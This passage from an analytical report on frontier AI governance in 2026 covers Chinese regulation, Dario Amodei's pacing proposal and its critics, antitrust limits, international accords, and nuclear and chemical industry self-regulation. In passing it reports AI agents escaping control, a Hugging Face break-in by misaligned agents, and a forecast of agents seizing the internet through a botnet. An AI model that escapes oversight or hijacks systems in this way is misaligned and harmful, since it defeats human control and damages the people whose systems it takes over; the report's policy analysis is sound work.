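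The most important change may be in the new five-year plan for digital development. Zhao (2026) reports in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* that the plan calls for a system of assessment and filing for agents. Companies might then have to submit agents to a process like the existing one for chatbots. The plan does not require labs to prove that their agents can't escape, and its effect on loss of control will depend on what regulators include in the assessment.

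### Whether Beijing can restrain every lab

On an optimistic reading, competition matters less in China because Beijing can impose caution on every lab at once. A lab under a national order would know that its domestic rivals had stopped too, much as under the common rule in Gan's race model. Because much of the pressure on Chinese labs comes from other Chinese labs, such an order could help even if American labs carried on.

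Beijing has the power to discipline technology companies. Regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market listing in 2020 and had DiDi's ride-hailing app removed from app stores in 2021. In April 2026 they blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. The OpenClaw notices also show that the government can act within days when it sees a threat to its own systems.

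But none of these cases involved limits on model training. The Manus decision kept a valuable company out of foreign ownership, and the OpenClaw notices restricted a free foreign program in government offices. Neither shows that Beijing would make its leading labs give up months of progress to reduce loss-of-control risk.

The record so far better fits the sceptical reading, that China's rules govern uses and content but not frontier training. One ChinaTalk writer said the government did not seem to check new models for dangerous hacking or biological abilities, and noted that Moonshot had released Kimi K3 without visible scrutiny. K3's escape in August brought no publicly known penalty.

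The legal position also weakens the optimistic case. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development of AI that could threaten human survival, which implies that current law doesn't clearly grant it. Beijing could probably stop a lab without explicit authority, but companies would have little reason to prepare for an order improvised in an emergency.

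### The plan to keep the strongest models at home

Beijing may already be considering a limit that would deprive Chinese labs of foreign customers and much of the publicity that free models bring. On 7 July Reuters reported that regulators were discussing whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk, the options included keeping future models off the public market or limiting them to domestic use.

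The discussion didn't visibly affect the next two Kimi models. Moonshot published K3's weights 20 days after the Reuters report and K3.1 Pro's in November. This is evidence against a general ban, but Beijing might still restrict a more dangerous model. K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking, so officials may have decided it was safe enough to share.

ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about what will happen when a Chinese lab matches Anthropic's Mythos. One put a 65% chance on a staged release starting with ministries and trusted companies, while another thought the government would most likely keep the model secret. These are informal guesses, but they show how hard it is to predict Beijing's plans for such a model from the existing rules.

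If the state restricted overseas access to a model, it would be imposing costly restraint on the lab, probably mainly for national security. Officials worry about foreigners using a Chinese model to attack Chinese systems, and may want to keep the model's hacking abilities for themselves. Neither concern requires the lab to train more slowly, and the government could even give it more chips and ask it to train faster.

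Keeping the weights private would still make some loss-of-control problems easier to handle, because the lab could repair or withdraw a model after release. But foreign researchers could no longer download and test the best Chinese models. American labs would also know less about how far behind their rivals were, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

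## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI and the answers to it

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every frontier lab to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed starting with outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits for labs in democratic countries, and eventually including China. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, but the American and Chinese governments had not. Amodei's sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), added principles for a law and listed steps Anthropic was taking on its own.

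Amodei published the September essay four days after posts by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had spread widely online (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Coxon had resigned, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. The timing suggests that Amodei may have been answering Coxon, but Amodei gives two other reasons in the essay.

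One reason for the proposal is that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work to build its successors. The other is the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei thinks that within six to 12 months, agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast is about systems that don't exist yet, and it depends on AI abilities continuing to grow as fast as he expects.

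Amodei saw little point in the pause others proposed in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or act on their own well enough to be worth studying. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the danger.

### What the labs would give up

Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, doesn't stop training. It gives companies time to make a model safe and outsiders time to confirm that they have. His November essay proposes five rules for companies at or near the frontier, which Parekh summarises in more detail:

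| Rule | What a lab would give up | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | The option of assessing a model only at release, and of keeping serious incidents private | Regulators or independent evaluators |
| Testing and auditing | The final say over whether to train or release a model | Government agencies or testers they license |
| Embedded evaluators | Privacy, because outsiders would have access like an employee's | The evaluators |
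| A waiting period | The use of its best new model for capability research for 60 to 90 days | Probably the embedded evaluators |
| Capability thresholds | The right to train or deploy a model whose safety has not kept up | A qualified government agency |

In September Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that labs spend on capability research. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a lab for making its models safer, whereas a limit on compute only slows it down. Parekh thinks that the testing and threshold rules together come close to a licence to train. Amodei wants existing liability law to stay in force, so obeying the rules wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

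Embedded evaluators are the main way of checking compliance. Outsiders can't see when a lab starts a training run or which model its researchers are using, but an evaluator with a staff account can. Anthropic already has METR staff in this position. They can report a broken promise but can't stop a training run, so the plan also needs a government agency that can.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but doubts the reasoning behind it. He thinks Amodei has to assume that good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Amodei argues that Anthropic can lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's practices are still far from adequate, and that rivals also copy its speed.

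### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic is trying a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security staff can use it immediately.

Suppose Larkspur has 180 days of research to do before it can build its next model, and its newest model would make this research 1.5 times as fast. With the new model available immediately, the research would take 120 days. If Larkspur has to wait to use it, staff continue with the old model, so they lose only the extra speed. The delay is W × (1 − 1/k), where W is the length of the wait and k is the speed-up. A 14-day wait delays the research by less than five days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 20 to 30 days.

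The rule has a larger effect when AI speeds up research more. If the new model made research 20 times as fast, Larkspur could finish in nine days without a wait. A 14-day wait would lengthen that to about 22 days, and a 90-day wait to about 95. The waiting period would therefore slow research only slightly at today's pace but much more if AI progress became runaway, and Amodei presents it as a step towards preventing runaway progress.

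Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14 days almost laughable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that once AI is improving itself, it needs six more generations to become extremely capable. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. On the same assumption, the legal version would add up to 360 to 540 days, which is close to the year or two that Amodei wants. Häggström's arithmetic is therefore a much stronger objection to what Anthropic has promised than to the law it wants.

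His deeper objection is that if nobody knows which model will be the dangerous one, slowing down only delays the accident. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than drive more slowly. Amodei would answer that researchers can use the extra time to learn where the danger is, so the two disagree mostly about how much safety research can find out in a year.

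Labs can also easily weaken a wait. Anthropic decides which of its own models advance the frontier, and a lab under a legal rule could try to stay below the threshold by improving its models in small steps.

### Why the plan includes chip controls

Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls", the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The two aims are compatible because slowing down would reduce the American lead, which export controls help preserve.

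Suppose American labs are six months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same speed. If the American labs go at half speed for a year while Chinese labs continue at full speed, the Americans make six months of progress and the Chinese make 12, so the lead is gone. If a chip shortage holds the Chinese labs to three-quarters speed, the American labs keep a three-month lead. If China also agrees to half speed, the lead is unchanged.

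According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. He wants an extra year or two for safety, but American labs can't take that long and keep their lead unless something also slows the Chinese labs. He does not expect an agreement to come easily.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills in Congress. The Chip Security Act would enable exporters to verify where their chips are, the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking machines. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement greatly widened the American advantage in compute.

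The calculation may be too pessimistic about a slowdown without controls. Chinese labs learn from American models, and Washington has accused Moonshot of copying one. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, although nobody knows by how much.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether the lead matters so much. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He argues that a slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military domination, because factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why Amodei assumes that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

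### Support from rivals

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had good reason to welcome the plan if they were worried about safety but unwilling to stop alone. Public agreement from the main competitors makes it more believable that if one lab slows down, others will too. It may also help a government that wants to legislate limits, because companies that have endorsed them will find it harder to oppose them later.

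Altman, who supported the proposal, said OpenAI would put off selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Waiting makes sense for a company that expects to delay products, because public shareholders would probably complain. The delay could have cost OpenAI money, but the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

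On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The industry would raise the limits as safeguards were shown to work. But Parekh points out that their essay doesn't specify a waiting period, a role for government or anyone to enforce the limits.

Different companies also have selfish reasons to want a slowdown. A trailing lab gets time to catch up, and a leading one might use the rules to protect its position. The second possibility is why Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's role. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He doesn't think the industry should police itself. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection, because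 they would let a government agency block Anthropic's models too.

### Trump's refusal

Donald Trump rejected the idea in a series of posts on his social network that week. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

The case for refusing is serious. Slowing down would certainly set the United States back, while any benefit would depend on what China did in secret. A few months' lead in AI might decide who can defend their networks or win a war, and a country that gave up the lead might not get it back. People would also wait longer for new medicines and cheaper services. Anyone who considers loss of control unlikely and thinks the worst outcome is a China with better AI should reject a long slowdown.

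This reasoning is much weaker against delays of a few weeks, which leave most of the lead intact. A law could also let the government suspend the rules if China closed the gap. The administration has also not always opposed delay. According to Parekh, in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's.

Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had also dissented, two days before Amodei's essay. A cap on research compute would have made Nvidia's chips less valuable, though the thresholds Amodei now prefers would affect the company's sales less directly.

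### The Chinese answers

China's foreign ministry called the American warnings "fearmongering", and the Global Times described the approach as a "Cold War playbook". Both descriptions have support in Amodei's text. He asks for a slowdown that preserves the American lead, wants to keep chips from China, and proposes talks with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". According to Shultz, Amodei also told CBS News that his position on China was "hawkish". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan is meant to keep China in second place.

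Beijing can distrust the man proposing the remedy and still believe in the risk, as China's own Framework 3.0, published the same month, suggests.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, gave a more personal answer in a blog post he wrote on 13 September, a day after Amodei's essay. The post marked the release of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu loves his work writing kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run efficiently on its chips. He expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year.

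Liu keeps going because he believes stopping would change nothing. He argues that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies' models would still end his career. He concludes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Amodei makes much the same argument about authoritarian states, and each man adds to the pressure the other feels to continue.

Liu also worries about who will own the technology. He imagines one future in which everyone benefits from AI and another, like that of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves. He wants the most advanced models to be open and cheap for everyone, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that.

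A binding agreement would address Liu's point about the arms race, since his rivals would have to stop too, but not his fear about ownership. It might make that fear worse by leaving the strongest models with a few licensed companies. Liu is one engineer and does not speak for DeepSeek, which also profits from the openness he defends. But his post shows that a Chinese researcher can feel dread about AI and still see an American safety plan as a threat.

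### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and an agreement among the labs to delay training or selling a product could well break it. If one lab decides to wait six weeks and another independently does the same, neither has broken the law. If their chief executives agree to the delay over dinner, the government could prosecute them and customers could sue for three times their losses.

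Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust law. An American engineers' association banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the association in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, and held that competitors must take such an argument to Congress. Courts have good reason to be suspicious of companies that agree to go slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces exhaust pollution, and the carmakers settled.

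Labs can still cooperate by publishing safety research, warning one another about security flaws, and campaigning together for a law. Amodei acknowledges that some of the more effective kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. A broad exemption could let the largest labs fix prices or shut out newcomers in the name of safety, but a narrow one, limited to waiting periods and with officials present, would carry much less of that risk.

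A law would avoid most of the problem, because labs that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. It would also resemble the common rule that works best in Gan's race model. This gives Amodei's November plan an advantage over the voluntary limits in OpenAI's essay of the same day. But Congress would have to pass the law, and then either Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

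### Releases after September

The labs kept releasing models rapidly. The table lists the main releases from September to early December, along with the delays and cancellations that labs attributed to safety.

| Month | American releases | Chinese releases | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna; Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash; Z.ai's GLM-5.3, in stages | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
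| October | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6.1 Astra did not appear as planned |
| November to early December | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra; Google's Gemini 4 Neon | Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro | Anthropic postponed training its next model and paused general releases |

Google's conduct is the hardest to reconcile with what its AI chief said. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and the company was speeding up its releases. Musk told an audience in November that his next model, Grok 5, would overtake Anthropic's Opus 5.5 within two or three months, the International Business Times reported. Neither man broke a promise, since neither had promised to slow down alone, but endorsing the plan had not required them to give anything up.

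The number of releases is only a rough measure of whether labs slowed down, because they had probably finished much of the training for these models before Amodei wrote his essay. A lab that slowed its research in September might still have had several products ready to sell. The growth of models' abilities in 2027 will be a better measure.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest case of restraint in the name of pacing. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, and that no security incident prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He may extend the delay if Anthropic has not made enough progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic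 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Six weeks is longer than the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's main summer releases, so Anthropic could lose its place among American labs by delaying. Parekh reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved. They would otherwise be making the next model stronger. On the scale of response, the delay counts as costly restraint if Anthropic carries it out as described. The METR staff inside the company should be able to confirm whether it does.

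Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is to last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve, so it addresses misuse more than loss of control. It began after the company had put Fable 5.2 on sale.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, and Parekh puts the early rise at about 8%. Investors may have expected fewer accidents and lawsuits, or doubted that the delay would hurt sales. One day's trading doesn't show which explanation is right, but it weakens the claim that a listed company has to race to satisfy its shareholders.

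Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is publicly known to have delayed anything in order to slow AI development. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 comes closest, but it was a way to release the model carefully, not to slow research.

### What governments agreed

On 29 September Trump brought the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes it as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning nobody can enforce it in court.

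The accord is industry self-regulation that no regulator enforces, although it mentions possible future laws. It supports the part of Amodei's plan on evaluators but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Amodei signed it and called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled.

Trump and Xi Jinping had reached a narrower agreement when they met earlier that month. According to a footnote in Amodei's second essay, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation.

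A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it would not slow AI development in either country. If an American lab's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government. American officials could quickly call to correct them, but only after the lab had discovered that its agents were responsible and reported it. OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

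On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

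The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. It can't set a pace for the industry without the two governments that could bind nearly all the frontier labs. It could still be useful if the shared alerts reach labs that would otherwise learn of a danger from the news.

### Persuading the side being controlled

Export controls don't make an agreement impossible. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, yet in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting their nuclear missiles and missile defences. But by then the two sides were roughly equal in nuclear strength, and the treaties left both able to retaliate. Amodei proposes that China accept limits while it is behind, and he would maintain the export controls that help keep it behind.

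If the controls stay in place whatever Beijing does, they also give it no reason to agree. China would be short of chips whether it paced or raced, and racing would at least offer a chance to catch up. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling China to get limits that apply to both countries. The threat works only if Washington is willing to drop it once China complies.

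Amodei could reply that controls are useful even if they persuade nobody. They give American labs time to slow down first, and a visible slowdown might reassure Beijing that those labs are sincere about safety. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small piece of evidence for this. Chinese leaders may also restrain their labs for their own reasons, most likely after an accident at home.

Checking compliance with a deal would be difficult in any case. METR staff can work in Anthropic's offices, but Beijing is unlikely to let American evaluators work inside DeepSeek. Counting chips is more promising, because a large training run needs thousands of them and a lot of electricity. The location checks in the Chip Security Act could in principle help each government confirm that the other was complying. But China already suspects that such features are a way to spy on it or switch off its machines, and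 in 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the company's chips.

The bills that Amodei supports could also make a bargain harder. A president can offer to relax controls that his own officials wrote, even during a negotiation. If Congress writes the controls into law, he may need its permission first, and Chinese negotiators would have less reason to believe his offer.

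## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and chemicals after Bhopal

Rival companies can also restrain one another without a law or treaty. In industry self-regulation, they set safety rules and enforce them among themselves, with or without a state regulator behind them. The White House accord on AI is a one-page example. American nuclear utilities and chemical companies built much larger schemes after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Bhopal, and researchers have had decades to study the results.

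### An industry of hostages

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water drain from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged public trust in every company that ran a reactor.

The heads of those companies reacted within weeks. One of them later told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that by April and May they saw they had to make each other focus on safety. According to the NRC's record of the meeting, he admitted that the industry had equated safety with obeying regulations. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants.

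Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on well over a hundred interviews to describe what followed Three Mile Island. As his title suggests, the accident showed each utility that its future depended on how the others ran their plants. Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, counts 97 cancelled plants and billions of dollars in lost capital in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. The accident explains only some of those losses, because rising costs had led utilities to cancel plants before it happened.

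### Grades in a private room

The federal commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil drillers. The commission's chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO worked at the time. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came for that one inspection from companies other than the plant's owner. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review its report. It also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

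INPO had a budget of $99 million in 2010 and paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected. Government agencies often can't afford to do this.

Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it immediately. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

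The public never saw the grades, and INPO removed a plant's name before sharing lessons from its inspection with other companies. This let executives discuss failures without giving reporters or lawyers new material, but people living near a badly run plant couldn't find out its grade.

Attendance at the meeting was compulsory, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, told the magazine that he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. An AI lab's chief executive might pay more attention to an alarm in a test system if he had to explain it to his rivals.

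### Insurance as discipline

Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents. Trout examines when insurers can more than offset this by monitoring their customers, charging risky ones more, or refusing to cover them.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which nuclear utilities own together, has good reason to do all three. It covers damage to plants and the cost of lost power. Suppose 20 utilities own such an insurer in equal shares, and an accident at one utility's plant costs the insurer $200 million. Each utility bears $10 million of the loss, so the other 19 have a financial interest in how that utility runs its plant.

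NEIL's staff can read INPO's grades, and NEIL charges highly rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would risk losing its insurance. *Changing Business as Usual* found that no utility had ever tried. INPO can also suspend a member, although its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says it had never needed to.

### The regulator behind INPO

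INPO took years to gain this authority. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then strengthened it, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

INPO's best-known test came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems, including workers asleep on the job, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in March 1987. INPO then helped force out the utility's leaders in 1988. Peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years, so the case is better evidence for INPO and the NRC working together than for INPO working alone.

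World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years, INPO persuaded companies to close plants or delay starting them. These cases count as costly restraint on the scale of response, because the companies lost electricity sales while they fixed problems that the public may not have known about.

### How much safer the plants became

In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. INPO reported in 2007 that the median plant was producing more than 91% and that most plants had no such shutdowns in a year. Workers' total radiation exposure and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

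INPO was responsible for only part of this improvement. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed new requirements for training, control rooms and emergency planning. Many plants were new in the early 1980s, and their staff gained experience over time. Plants also earn more when they run without interruption, and this mattered more after many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s.

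Researchers can't easily separate these causes, because every American nuclear operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. In their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same problem in other industries where nearly all companies adopt a scheme at once.

Meltdowns are also too rare for their number to be a good measure of safety. If each of 100 reactors had a one in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, the country could expect one every century. The chance of going 30 years without one would be 74%, and it would still be 55% if the reactors were twice as dangerous, so a clean record is weak evidence of which risk is the true one. Smaller failures provide more evidence, but tracking them can miss serious danger. In 2002, after two decades of inspections by both INPO and the NRC, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio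 found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

The NRC placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). Critics would discount ratings from a regulator they consider too close to the industry. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) includes a warning that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself and that the NRC lacked the resources or commitment to do so. The NRC and the industry do work closely together, and jointly wrote *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

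INPO probably made plants safer. Rees's interviews and the shutdowns INPO obtained show how it could have done so, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the improvement it caused.

### Bhopal and a promise without inspectors

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000).

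Canadian chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in 1985. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it at the end of the decade and required every member to follow ten principles and six codes. Together, these listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

The codes required companies to have programmes but didn't specify results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target, and could in principle satisfy the code by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that ignored the rules, but had not done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. One board member described the approach as gentle, with no tough enforcement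 behind it.

Most of Responsible Care's early requirements therefore produced statements, or changes in practice that outsiders couldn't check. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question.

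### Whether members polluted less

Unlike INPO, Responsible Care did not cover many of the companies in its industry, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox used official records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because members tended to be large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

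The researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. One pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit that year, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that level.

Under this method, a member can fall behind even while its emissions drop. If a plant cuts its weighted emissions from 130 to 120 while the normal level for similar plants falls from 100 to 85, it goes from 30 above normal to 35 above.

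King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. But that analysis relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it can easily miss an effect. The study gives good reason to doubt that membership helped, and weaker reason to think it did harm.

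The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join Responsible Care. They looked for influences on membership that shouldn't directly affect the plant they were studying. For instance, if local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant makes the company join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed.

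They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-members. Average pollution was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of progress. Their earlier working paper, which used a smaller sample and focused on pollution relative to plant size, found no average reduction, and found increases of 7 to 9% only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it increased pollution.

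### Whether members had fewer accidents

The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favorable result on safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They examined accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and estimated that the programme prevented about three a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

In the raw figures, Responsible Care members had more accidents than non-members, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. Members may have run more dangerous plants, so the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for this. But the model implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. The estimate also rests on only 304 accidents and barely reaches statistical significance. A second method, which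 matched members with similar non-members, found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care may well have prevented accidents, but probably fewer than the 69% estimate suggests.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between pollution and accidents to who benefits from reducing each. A company that prevents an explosion saves on insurance and lawsuits, and it can often do this by making managers more attentive. Cutting pollution may require expensive new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to other people. If this explanation is right, voluntary rules work best where they make companies more aware of their own interests.

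### What outside certification changed

From 2005 the American Chemistry Council required every member to obtain certification from independent auditors, and members had until the end of 2007 to pass their first audits. This addressed the most obvious weakness of the old programme, but studies have found that it had little effect.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities.

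One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its pollution and safety, not whether it met a set level of performance. Another is that certification may have added little to what the law already required of every chemical company. Government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to an earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013).

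This is a warning for AI labs that use outside assessors, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. An assessor who checked only that a lab had a process for investigating alarms might have approved OpenAI's process in June 2026, when staff received an alarm and let the test continue.

### What differed, and what AI labs have

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later found that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure, impartial checks on members, and a way to revise the rules. The contrast between INPO and Responsible Care suggests that other features matter too.

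| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies | AI labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts the rest | Yes | Yes, mainly through reputation | Partly |
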